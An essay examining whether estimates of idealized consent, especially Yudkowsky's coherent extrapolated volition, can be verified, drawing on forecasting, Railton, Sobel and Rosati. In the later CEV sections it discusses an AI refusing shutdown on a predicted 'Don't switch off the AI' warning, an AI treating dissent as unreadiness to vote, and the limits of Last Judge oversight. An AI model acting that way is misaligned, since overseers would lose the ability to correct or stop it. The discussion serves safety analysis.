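# Can Estimates of Idealized or Fully Informed Consent Be Checked?

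## What an estimate of idealized consent claims and what it would take to check it

Idealized consent is the agreement people would give to something if they knew more and had thought about it longer and better. Political philosophers have reasoned from imagined agreements at least since Thomas Hobbes. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, describes the usual procedure, in which the theorist imagines idealized agents in an idealized situation, works out which rules they would choose, and offers that choice as the justification of the rules for actual people. More recently, the idea has appeared in plans for artificial intelligence. Because people's requests often rest on mistakes, some proposals would have a very powerful AI act on what people would want without those mistakes. An AI could also claim authority over people on the same basis, or a government could claim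 it on the AI's behalf. Here, "mandate" means that claimed authority.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary political philosophers distinguish de facto authority from normative authority. A state has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey it, while normative authority is roughly the right to be obeyed. A capable AI might acquire de facto authority without anybody's agreement. People who cite an estimate of idealized consent are trying to establish normative authority.

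An estimate of idealized consent describes people who do not exist, so nobody can ask them anything. Whether anyone can still check the estimate depends on what it claims and what checking requires.

### Fred and the two boxes

An example from Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, separates the kinds of consent involved. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the person helping him knows it is in box B.

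Fred's request is actual consent, the agreement that a real person gives with the knowledge they actually have. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, requires among other things that binding consent be voluntary and that its content be acceptable, so an agreement to become a slave does not bind. These conditions apply to an event that took place, so one can investigate them as one investigates other events.

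Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. The conditions can be anything. "Fred would take box B if it were the only box left" is a claim of hypothetical consent, even though it does not assume an improved Fred. Stark warns against confusing hypothetical consent with two kinds of actual consent. One is tacit consent, where a person's conduct, such as accepting the benefits of an arrangement, counts as a sign of real agreement. The other is real agreement about a hypothetical situation, such as a promise to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still being repaired.

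Fully informed consent is hypothetical consent under the condition that the person has all the relevant information. (In medicine, "informed consent" usually means an actual agreement that a patient gives after an explanation.) The only relevant information for Fred is where the diamond is. If he had known that, he would have asked for box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is box B although his decision is box A.

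Idealized consent also imagines the person as a better thinker. Yudkowsky's Fred also wants to kill a man named Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Suppose that a look inside Fred's mind shows this is a rationalization. Fred hates Steve, but sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, he would reject the plan and be horrified by it. The claim is about a Fred with more self-knowledge and different passions, not one with new facts about Steve, and the helper can't produce that Fred by opening a box.

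Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), applies this to everyone at once. It says that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The AI should act only where the wishes of these improved people largely agree. Yudkowsky does not claim that the estimate confers a right to rule, and writes that a CEV "has no moral authority".

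The claim about the boxes can be checked in a minute by opening both, letting Fred look, and asking him which he wants. His answer can prove the helper wrong, since he may have grown fond of box A or been enjoying the gamble. The test still requires a small inference, because the claim was about what Fred would have chosen a minute ago had he known, and the test shows what he chooses now that he does know. But nothing else of importance has changed in him, so his answer can stand in for the hypothetical Fred's. Yudkowsky remarks that the two Freds are so close that people skip the extrapolation and just say that Fred wants box B.

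Fred, who in the story is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of computers, could instead be asked what the code of a safe superintelligence should look like. To answer, he would have to learn many disciplines, consider moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Yudkowsky guesses that this would take years even with a crash course, and doubts that today's Fred would recognize the later one.

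Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance", and his three grades of it correspond fairly well to how a claim could be tested. At short distance, the person would readily accept the extrapolation if somebody explained it, so the test is to explain it and ask. At medium distance, the person would need extended education and argument to accept it. One could slowly try that on a few volunteers, but it would be unclear whether other teachers would have led them to different conclusions. At long distance, the person finds the extrapolated wish incomprehensible, so asking would only baffle them. Yudkowsky thinks a human helping a friend should stop at the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of meddling. That rule also keeps the helper within the range where the friend can be asked, though he does not put it this way.

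No living person can report what all of humanity would think after long reflection. Billions of people would have changed in many respects over a long time, and they would have changed together, since each would have been arguing with the others. A person today can report only what they think now, or what they think after something like a weekend of reading.

### What election day supplies

A forecast doesn't have this problem merely because it is about something that has not happened yet. Fisher (2026) noted in *US midterms 2026* that, on the morning of the United States midterms of November 3, 2026, poll-based forecasters and prediction markets were nearly certain that the Democrats would win the House of Representatives. Nobody could check that forecast until the votes were counted, which took only days.

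The count is what statisticians call ground truth: a correct answer, obtained independently of the estimate, against which one can score the estimate. A common rule for the scoring is the Brier score. Take the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the result:

Brier score = (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 or 0.

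A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The forecasting site FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a 98 percent chance of winning the House. They won, so its score is (0.98 − 1)², or 0.0004. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports 0.0003, presumably from an unrounded probability, and 0.026 for a rival that gave the Democrats an 84 percent chance. Morris's conflict of interest in grading his own site's model matters little here, because the result is public and anyone can redo the arithmetic.

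The vote count also revealed an error that could not have been found from the polls alone. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) reports that the polling average for the House vote had Democrats ahead by nearly 9 percentage points, while the count as of November 11 had them ahead by a little under 14. In 21 of 27 races for governor and Senate, the polls understated the Democratic margin by at least 2 points. Because the errors mostly ran in the same direction, averaging more polls of the same kind would have left most of the shared error in place.

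One election is still weak evidence about a forecaster, as opposed to a forecast. A good model would be expected to produce a 98 percent forecast that comes true, but so would a reckless one that assigns 98 percent to everything likely. Telling them apart takes many scored forecasts, and some events are too rare to provide them. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) titled their paper *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. Even so, each election adds to a record that forecasters use. Fisher points out that the 2026 forecasts drew on polling errors from earlier years.

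There is no record of estimates of idealized consent being checked against outcomes. In Yudkowsky's illustration of such an estimate, an approximate extrapolation of humanity's volition might give 99 percent confidence that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 percent of the population agreeing on some proposition. This resembles a poll result with a margin of error, but it is unclear what event could show whether it was right.

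The estimate is about the result of a perfect extrapolation, so that result is the obvious thing to check it against. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can obtain it in advance. He says in the same passage that nobody can simulate people perfectly, whatever the computing power, and that there is no way to extrapolate humanity perfectly "before running the process".

A poll of living people could not check the estimate, because it measures actual consent. The estimate is that people would change their minds, so finding that 35 percent agree today would not count against it.

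Waiting for a future vote by real people looks more promising, though the vote would be only a proxy, meaning observable evidence about idealized consent, and how good a proxy it was would be open to dispute. Yudkowsky imagines that people may one day be wise enough to vote directly. Suppose that two centuries from now they do, and 80 percent vote yes, a result inside the estimate's interval. The match would be little evidence that the estimate had been accurate, because these voters would have grown up in a world that the AI had been shaping all along on the basis of that estimate. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on the proposal, raises the same difficulty about asking an AI to predict what civilizations would think in a thousand years, because the AI itself affects what they will think. If the vote went the other way, a defender of the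 estimate could answer that these people had not reflected in the right manner.

That last reply is possible because nobody has settled what the right manner is. Election law specifies in advance who may vote and what counts as a valid ballot. The corresponding rules for idealized consent would have to specify what counts as knowing more or reasoning better, and Arbital concedes that even terms like "know more" seem complicated and loaded with values. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an essay critical of CEV, argues further that the proposal contains no theory of what in a person can become wise. If that is correct, people could be shown the perfect extrapolation and be unable to recognize it.

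The 99 percent confidence level adds another difficulty. A forecaster whose 99 percent intervals contain the truth only 95 percent of the time will miss about five times in a hundred instead of once. Detecting that difference takes about a hundred scored estimates, but no estimates of idealized consent would have been scored.

### The argument that nobody can verify the mandate

With these pieces it is possible to write out the case for unverifiability so that each step is open to attack.

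1. A claim of idealized consent reports the answer that an idealized population, the improved versions of real people, would give to some question.
2. No idealized population exists, so nobody can put the question to it.
3. To score an estimate, one needs the correct answer, obtained independently of the estimate.
4. So nobody can score an estimate of idealized consent (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. If nobody can score an estimate, nobody can verify it.
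6. To verify a mandate that rests on an estimate of idealized consent, it is necessary and sufficient to verify the estimate.
7. So nobody can verify such a mandate (from 4, 5 and 6).

Premise 2 is the hardest to deny, but it can be questioned. A simulation of an improved Fred might be so detailed that it was itself a person, and then there would be someone to ask. Yudkowsky treats this as something to avoid, and thinks that even such a simulation would diverge from the real Fred through quantum effects. We would also still have to show that the simulated person was the right improved Fred, which was the original problem. Premises 5 and 6 are easy to overlook because people tend to leave them out when they make the argument in conversation. They go straight from "nobody can poll these people" to "so the mandate is unverifiable", skipping substantial steps.

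The word "unverifiable" also covers three situations. Sometimes it means only that nobody has checked, or that checking would take too many resources. Fred's boxes were in that position before anyone opened them, and opening them resolves it.

An estimate is uncheckable in a stronger sense when it has a correct answer that no possible observation would reveal directly. Suppose Fred had died before the boxes were opened. He would surely have preferred the one with the diamond in it. Nobody will ever be able to score that statement, yet most people would call it well supported, which makes premise 5 harder to defend. The support comes from what Fred said he wanted and from what people in his position generally do. Much of the dispute is about how far that kind of evidence can also support claims about what a whole population would want after centuries of thought.

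The remaining possibility is that the question has no single correct answer. Yudkowsky expects that Fred would probably write different AIs in different possible futures, even if he took the same crash course in each. If so, "the AI that Fred would write" may not refer to any one AI, and better instruments would not help.

If the numbered argument works, it establishes the second of these. It does not show that the claim lacks an answer. Anyone who thinks the difficulty is only practical needs to say which observation would settle the claim.

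The main views about idealized consent differ over which premise of the argument is false. Yudkowsky treats idealized consent as an ordinary question of fact. He rejects premise 5 because he thinks knowledge of real minds can support an estimate that nobody will ever score. Others reject premise 1 because they think there is often no single answer to estimate. If improved versions of the same people would disagree with one another, there is no such thing as the answer they would give. Those who think a mandate should not rest on a forecast of consent reject premise 6. They agree with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Stark quotes, that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", so even a perfectly accurate estimate would not support the mandate.

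## The view that idealized consent is an ordinary question of fact

People who treat idealized consent as an ordinary question of fact think that claims about it can be true and well supported, even though the idealized population does not exist. On their view, facts about real people determine what those people would come to want under idealized conditions. Similarly, a shopkeeper can know that a glass would break if somebody dropped it on a stone floor without dropping it himself, because the glass is brittle and he has seen others like it break.

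Railton (1986) worked out a careful version of this idea in *Moral Realism*. His account is about what is good for a person, which can differ from what the person would agree to, but it shows how evidence about a real person can support a claim about an imaginary one.

### Lonnie's glass of milk

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make it worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Loeb (1995) quotes the general formula that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he saw his present situation with full information and without errors of reasoning.

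Lonnie-Plus already has all the information, so he wants no more for himself, but Lonnie may badly need some. Because the question is about Lonnie, the account asks what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were about to be in Lonnie's position.

Railton thinks that Lonnie's condition and circumstances make the claim true, including his dehydration, his tastes, his ability to acquire new ones and the drinks he can get. Lonnie-Plus's wants don't make it true, so it doesn't matter that there is no Lonnie-Plus to ask. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. Suppose the laws of physics give a uranium sample a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate. An ideally informed observer would assign that event a probability of one fifth, but the physics explains the observer's opinion, not the other way around. Similarly, the state of Lonnie's body, which a doctor can examine, explains what Lonnie-Plus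 would advise.

Railton sets two conditions for treating something as real. It must be what it is regardless of what we think about it, and it must affect us in ways that can shape our thinking. Lonnie's interest in clear liquids meets both. He gives in to his desire for milk and soon feels much worse. He then buys several bottles of 7-Up and wakes up the next morning feeling better. After more trips and more upset stomachs, he wants clear drinks instead of milk when he is ill, perhaps without knowing why. His wants have moved toward what Lonnie-Plus would have advised, so observing the real Lonnie gives us evidence that nobody could get from Lonnie-Plus.

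There is less evidence of this kind for claims about matters less like an upset stomach. Learning from experience takes repeated trials with results that the person notices. People can't hand the government to an AI several times to see how they feel afterward, and Railton says that people can live out a normal life without ever recognizing some of their most fundamental interests.

It is also harder to estimate what an idealized person would want when the thing in question is valued for its own sake. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable abroad and wants to turn on the radio, although there is only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment, and an observer has to estimate whether an improved David would want him to go. In Lonnie's case, an observer can infer that an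 improved Lonnie would want him to drink clear liquids because they would help his health, which nearly everyone wants. If music is good for David in itself, there is no further goal to reason from. Knowing that he is already a fan would help, but some people who have never listened to music would love it. Zhuang considers the reply that there may be a fact about David's good even if we don't know what it is. That reply doesn't help anyone check an estimate, though David can at least go to the festival and see whether he enjoys it.

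Railton suggests in a footnote how we might get from small improvements in what a person knows to full information. We are fairly confident about the effects of limited changes, such as what Lonnie would want if he learned what milk would do to him. A large change could be a long series of limited ones, and we could be about as confident about each step. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he calls "a big 'if'".

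Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that economists can often reconstruct what people would prefer with accurate information and considered judgment. They can use choices that people would repeat, eye-tracking data on whether people looked at all the options, and factual questions that test whether people understood the choice. One method he discusses, by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, ranks one option above another only if people never choose the second when they could have the first. If people's choices flip with irrelevant features of the situation, the method leaves the ranking open, unless some of the choices rested on a demonstrable mistake. This approach is a reasonable way to check claims about modestly informed people. But Fumagalli deliberately does not extend his defence to the preferences people would have with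 complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, a version of the theory he calls "extreme (and untenable)".

### Fifty years of watching

CEV aims at the version that he gives up. When asked how to extrapolate a person, Yudkowsky described upgrading their mind by inserting new knowledge, having them think for a year, and seeing what their opinion is after they have grown up for fifty years. The AI would use a detailed model of the person to approximate an idealized version of the result, without anyone actually carrying out these steps. Yudkowsky wants to define the question so that approximating its answer is "a question of simple fact", which an AI can treat like any other prediction.

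The advantage of this definition is that people can accept it before they agree on the answer. Arbital uses the analogy of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's number, but both could accept an AI told to work out the number from evidence. The analogy is less helpful for checking, because the scientists can run an experiment.

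Arbital also says that, on the theory behind CEV, "What is right?" becomes a "mixed logical and empirical question". The empirical part is what people are like, and the logical part is what follows from applying certain changes to them. Neither part specifies which changes to apply, such as whether the new knowledge comes before or after the year of thinking, or who is around to argue with during the fifty years. Once somebody fixes these details, there may well be a fact about the result. But two teams that fix them differently are asking different questions, so their answers could differ and both be correct.

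Yudkowsky thinks that a whole population might be easier to predict than one person, and simple arithmetic partly supports this. If eight billion people each had an independent 30 percent chance of wanting something, then 95 times in 100 the share who wanted it would fall within about a thousandth of a percentage point of 30 percent. But the people in CEV grow up together, argue, imitate one another and follow the same leaders, so their choices are not independent. In the extreme case, where they all make the same choice, there is a 30 percent chance that everyone wants the thing and a 70 percent chance that nobody does, so the population is as hard to predict as a single person.

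He doesn't expect the AI to have an answer to everything, and he proposes three measures, which he calls ad hoc, for deciding when it should hold back. One of them, "spread", is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is. You might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random at the quantum level, unknown, or too hard to compute. The AI should then work out the range of possible wishes and leave the options open until people decide. Spread combines cases where no answer exists yet with cases where the AI can't find the answer, and the 30 percent figure doesn't show which kind of case it is.

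"Muddle" is self-contradiction. A muddled person would not want the banana if they got it, but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Arbital gives a similar example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. People can sometimes resolve this kind of muddle themselves. Fumagalli cites experiments in which people were willing to revise circular choices once they noticed the circle. If they don't resolve it, the AI in Yudkowsky's scheme should give the wish less weight, so a minor, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 percent.

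The remaining measure, distance, is separate from uncertainty, because an AI could be very confident about a wish that would baffle the person today. Distance alone is therefore not a reason for the AI to stop guessing, but it reduces what the AI may do based on the guess.

Yudkowsky calls the combination of spread and muddle "chaos". When there is too much of it, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown, rather than guess. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the whole attempt to fail "visibly and safely".

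These rules are sensible, but they protect people only from uncertainty that the AI detects. The AI calculates spread and muddle from its own model, and a bad model can produce confident, consistent results. Yudkowsky jokes about a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. In a steady wind the leaves would wave the same way every time, so measured spread and muddle would both be zero and the AI would not contact its programmers. A realistic fault would be harder to spot. For example, a model might overestimate how much people defer to experts and so push every extrapolation in the same direction.

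The plant would probably fail another test. Yudkowsky expects that if the AI couldn't predict human moral judgments, the project would fail early and harmlessly. One can check these predictions against the judgments that existing people make. But this check doesn't cover the fifty years of growing up, and an AI could predict people well as they are while misjudging how they would change.

### Distant wishes as warnings

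Another safeguard limits how the AI uses a prediction. Suppose there is an 80 percent probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason anyone today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. As distance and spread increase, a prediction should lose force as an instruction much faster than as a warning. Ruling out a narrow range of futures should also require less agreement among people than steering humanity into one.

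This rule makes sense as a way to limit the damage from errors. If the prediction about cheesecake is wrong, sparing the cakes does little harm, while organizing a civilization around cheesecake does a great deal. Weaker evidence is enough when a mistake would do little harm, and to that extent the rule reduces the need for verification. But it does nothing to check the prediction, and it can make checking harder. A warning is a prediction that people would regret something, and if the AI prevents that thing, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

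Obeying a warning can also be very disruptive. Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation will reveal which of today's normal practices people will come to see as crimes, as they did with slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. "Don't send children to school" has the form of a warning, but obeying it would disrupt life in every country. "Don't switch off the AI" is also a warning, and it rules out only a narrow range of futures. An AI that was wrong about this second warning could act on it with relatively little agreement, and people would then find it hard to correct the AI about anything else.

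The rule may not even cover the most important decision. Yudkowsky intends CEV as a first step, in which the AI estimates what system people would want in its place and may then rewrite itself completely. Later in the same essay, he worries that strict requirements for agreement would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He therefore makes his rules about agreement and influence optional in the initial system.

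### One bit from the Last Judge

Before the AI does anything irrevocable, someone Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge could look at the outcome it predicts. The programmers would pick a tolerant, broad-minded person, who could only answer "proceed" or "stop" and could not ask for changes. In Yudkowsky's view, the programmers have no right to steer humanity's future, but they may always decline to go ahead.

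He also gives the best reason for doubting the bit. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had forced every state to end slavery. Abolitionists might be glad of that, but he expects most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. He is certain that something about the world after superintelligence would horrify people today, however good that world was. So we should expect a judge to be horrified by an accurate extrapolation as well as by a botched one.

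How much the programmers learn from the bit depends on how differently the judge reacts to accurate and faulty extrapolations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge would stop 60 percent of accurate extrapolations and 90 percent of faulty ones, and that the programmers initially think both kinds are equally likely. If the judge returns 0, the chance that the extrapolation is accurate falls from 50 percent to 40 percent, which is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9). If the judge returns 1, it rises to 80 percent, which is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1). A more tolerant judge would stop fewer accurate extrapolations but would probably let more faulty ones through too. Nobody knows the real percentages. Finding them would require a record of how judges reacted to extrapolations whose accuracy had been established in another way.

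The judge would be most useful against gross failures. Fred may not know what a paperclip is, but Yudkowsky is surely right that Fred would not want an AI to tile the solar system with paperclips. A judge who saw that outcome would return 0, and it is hard to imagine how wiser people could show that score to be mistaken.

Other cases are much less clear. Suppose the AI let infants develop in whatever direction their own minds pointed, so that they never grew into ordinary human beings. The judge would see weeping parents and read sage philosophical justifications. This could be an atrocity, or the judge could be in the position of the Americans of 1800. Yudkowsky does not expect this case to arise, but says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

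Each new attempt also weakens the test. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and says a team that needs more is incompetent. The invented numbers illustrate why he sets such a low limit. If every candidate is faulty and each has an independent 10 percent chance of getting past the judge, the chance that at least one passes is 27 percent after three tries (1 − 0.9³) and 81 percent after sixteen. Arbital similarly argues that after a dozen attempts to define CEV, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

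Yudkowsky isn't sure that a Last Judge will be necessary. His rule is to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do", and he applies it to checking too, so the programmers should verify before launch that the AI is significantly better than they are at telling whether such an AI works sensibly. They could do some of this by planting faults in test designs and seeing whether the AI found them. This method would not extend to accounts of what humanity would want after long reflection, because the programmers don't have the right account and so couldn't be sure that a planted one was wrong.

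### Debugging and the temptation to override

Letting people inspect the outcome before it takes effect helps them catch faults, but it also creates what Arbital calls moral hazard, the temptation to replace humanity's answer with their own. Arbital imagines that the ancient Greeks had built a CEV. If they look at the result first, the lack of glorious deaths in combat horrifies them and tempts them to override it. If they refuse to look, they may miss a fault that turns their world into paperclips. Yudkowsky would rather al-Qaeda programmers never found out that everyone ends up an atheist, because they might then interfere with the result.

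The single bit is a compromise between these dangers. Arbital suggests that the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that no other information gets out. This prevents tampering, but it also withholds nearly everything a tester would want to know. Programmers who learn only that the answer was 0 can't tell whether their AI had a bug or their judge had old-fashioned tastes, so they don't know what to fix. Arbital also warns that the simulated future could contain things that hijack the judge's mind, in which case a 1 would not be independent evidence of anything.

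Another of Arbital's proposals gets around the old-fashioned judge by improving the judge. The AI extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, then lets these improved contributors vote yes or no on the extrapolation of everybody. The proposal is meant for the case in which most of humanity remains selfish even after reflection, and it might help there. But it is a weak test of accuracy, because the contributors' vote is another estimate of idealized consent that nobody has checked. The same AI would presumably make both estimates, so a fault in its method could distort both.

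The AI could also explain its conclusions to the public and see who objects, at least for conclusions at short distance. Yudkowsky opposes this because he guesses that a CEV that argued with people, or even displayed its reasoning, would hurt them, since they should invent their own philosophies. But when humans claim to know what Fred wants, Yudkowsky treats Fred's disagreement as decisive if he has heard the argument, and says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. A government that cited an AI's estimate against the protests of its citizens would fail that test. Yudkowsky says that "different precautions apply" to the AI itself, but these are mostly the ones described above, and the public can't see most of them working.

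### Creating the people who are missing

Since there are no fully informed people to ask, one could try to produce some. The most literal way would be to carry out the fifty years with volunteers. Researchers would teach a few thousand people, give them company and time to think, and record what they wanted at the end. If an AI had predicted the answers in a sealed file at the start, the researchers could score its predictions, and a large error would be strong evidence against its method.

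The experiment would test predictions about those volunteers under that teaching. Anyone who took the result as humanity's idealized consent would also have to assume that the teaching was an improvement. They would have to assume, too, that the volunteers changed their minds because of what they learned, and not because they had aged or wanted to please their teachers. A comparison group that aged without the lessons would help separate the effect of age, and comparing groups taught by rival teachers would show how much the result depended on the teaching.

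Two further problems would remain. Railton points out that giving people information may disturb the interests one is trying to measure. He does not think this justifies scepticism, since asking people about their ordinary preferences disturbs those too, but he says investigators need a theory of the disturbance. The second problem is that the volunteers would have learned among billions of people who had not, whereas in CEV everybody grows up together.

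Emulations, which are computer copies of particular people's brains that run as minds, would remove some of these limits if anyone could make them. At a thousand times human speed, fifty years would take about 18 days. Researchers could start many copies from the same state, teach them the same material in different orders, and count how often they agreed, which would directly measure how much their conclusions varied. This would verify what the copies came to want. Applying the results to the original people requires assuming that a copy changes over decades of thought as the original would have, and researchers could compare the two only for the short time before their experiences diverged.

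It also presupposes that making the copies is acceptable. An emulation able to consent is plausibly a person, who may object to being a test subject. If that person agrees, the agreement is their own actual consent. Simulations crude enough not to be conscious would avoid creating such people, but Yudkowsky admits that they might have systematic biases, including about which simulations are conscious.

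The remaining possibility is to wait until people can vote on the matter themselves. Yudkowsky describes CEV as a breathing space in which humanity can grow up, with a switch to direct voting when people can handle it. The vote would be a poor test of the AI's original estimate, because the AI would have shaped the voters' world. But it would still be actual consent, and nobody would need the estimate after that.

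This assumes the vote takes place. Yudkowsky wants the switch to happen automatically, once people are wise enough that their decisions no longer conflict with their volitions. But the AI would judge that conflict by its own estimate of their volitions. If the estimate were wrong, people who had become wise would keep disagreeing with it, and the AI would take their disagreement as a sign that they were not ready to vote. Fixing a date in advance would avoid this, but people might then vote before they were ready.

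## The view that there is often no single answer to estimate

Waiting until people are ready to vote makes sense if growing wiser would lead them to a particular answer. Several philosophers doubt that it would, because a person can learn and mature in many ways, and equally good ways might leave the same person with different opinions. If so, there is often no single answer for an estimate of idealized consent to get right, even with complete data. Premise 1 of the argument for unverifiability would then be false, because it assumes that an idealized population would give a definite answer.

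A reflection path is one order and manner in which a person could learn, reason and change. A question is indeterminate if it has no single correct answer, as opposed to having one that nobody can find. Suppose Nora would accept government by an AI after following one sensible reflection path and refuse it after following another, equally sensible one. Even if a perfect simulation showed everything about how she would develop on both paths, it might still be indeterminate whether she would accept "on reflection". Railton's route to full information by small steps works only if cases like Nora's don't arise.

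Most of the arguments come from work on well-being, which asks what is good for a person rather than what she would agree to. They also apply to consent, because both questions depend on what an improved version of the person would want.

### Too many ideal selves

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that it is "unworkable" to define a person's well-being by what she would prefer if she were fully informed. One of his reasons is that people's outlooks change over their lives. A woman named Nora might give different advice at 20 and at 70, even if she had full information at both ages, so there is an idealized Nora for every moment of her life. Anyone using this definition has to either pick one, which requires a reason for listening to Nora at 43 rather than at 44, or combine them and decide how much each one counts. Full information might bring them all into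 agreement, but someone would have to argue for that, because facts about the world don't obviously remove the difference between a young woman's taste for risk and an old woman's.

Sobel also doubts that one mind can compare very different lives fairly. He assumes that a person must have lived some lives to judge them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. To judge self-government, for example, Nora might need to know what it is like to care about winning an argument at a town meeting. To judge government by an AI, she might need to know how easy life feels to someone who has never had to attend one. If she lives the two lives one after the other, she will bring the habits of the first into the second.

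Sobel therefore considers giving her amnesia between lives, so that she comes to each one fresh, and restoring all her memories at the end. The Nora who then remembers both lives has her own outlook. Suddenly recalling forty contented years is different from living them, and Sobel thinks she may be unable to weigh them as she would have at the time. He adds that the procedure might drive her mad, or accustom her to such perfection that she would think the ordinary Nora better off dead.

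Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that our ability to value things as we do depends heavily on the limitations that full information removes. Nora may love town meetings partly because she has only one life and doesn't know how the vote will go. An adviser without those limitations might know everything about that love but be unable to feel it.

In *Against utilitarianism*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern breaks Sobel's argument into premises and rejects the first, that the judge of lives must never make a mistake. Gwern argues that a judge who has lived only some of the lives, or who sometimes contradicts herself, could still give good advice. Gwern also objects that the argument would count against any moral system, since one can invent cases in which a judge following that system would go wrong.

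This is a good reply if a correct ranking of lives exists and the judge is approximating it. But a judge can be mistaken only if there is a right answer, and Sobel's objections raise doubts about whether anything makes one answer right. A commenter on the essay accepts that sometimes nothing does. If some informed versions of a person recommend life A and others life B, the commenter thinks the two lives may be incomparable for that person. Just as a definition of baldness should leave some heads as borderline cases, a theory of well-being may leave some pairs of lives unranked.

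Sobel still defended idealizing in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), using the example of a careful test of which ice cream people like best. The tester has people clean their palates between flavors, keeps them equally hungry, and varies the order of the samples. These precautions give people a more accurate idea of what eating each flavor is like, and Sobel thinks informing people about their options has the same purpose.

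Such precautions are much harder to take with whole lives. Water removes the taste of toothpaste, but the only known way to remove the effect of forty years of self-government on a person's outlook is something like the amnesia that caused the problem above. And if people's favorite flavor still depended on the order of tasting after every precaution, a sensible tester would stop looking for the true favorite and report that these people have no settled favorite among those flavors.

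### Whether the informed self is still her

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a different worry, that becoming fully informed might change a person too much for the resulting self to speak for her. Norlin (1995), in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this feels to them, her fully informed self must have empathy. The woman has none, so she may not care what her empathetic self wants for her. Similarly, if a person hates chocolate, the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her give her no reason to order chocolate pie. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, quotes Rosati as saying that such a person may "contend that the fully informed person [is] not really her".

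For consent, the worry is that a forecaster could predict the answer correctly but attribute it to the wrong person. A thoroughly transformed Nora might say yes to the AI, but if the transformation replaced most of what she now cares about, it would not follow that Nora herself would say yes.

Rosati is unsure how much this proves. Shemmer reports that she doesn't require the informed self to be the same person in the ordinary sense. She thinks we can give its reactions authority as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want a better view of our lives. But she warns that the process changes so much that it could introduce traits the original person would find repugnant. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to a related argument of Rosati's by counting a person's ideals among that person's motivations. If Nora is determined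 never to become meek, an idealization of her has to start from that determination along with other facts about her.

Rosati also argues that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. In Norlin's example, someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. The person is deciding whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or stifle them, whereas someone who chooses licorice over peach ice cream doesn't acquire new tastes by eating it. To appreciate either life fully, one must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality left on which to base a preference.

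Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that imagining this adviser leads to vexing problems, but not that the adviser couldn't exist. He adds that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about the options. A more modest account could be based on what the person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. That would also make checking easier, because we can learn more from the real Nora's answers the less she differs from the idealized one. But people can develop their capacities in more than one direction, so the modest account doesn't guarantee a single idealized Nora either.

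Shemmer gives an example in which people with the same information can reach different conclusions. Your fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which his information permits but does not require, and he now wants you to convert too. Even if somebody told you about his wish, you would have no good reason to convert, because he could reasonably have remained an unbeliever with the same information. Shemmer therefore limits the informed self to advice that he could justify, at least in principle, to somebody you have good reason to trust.

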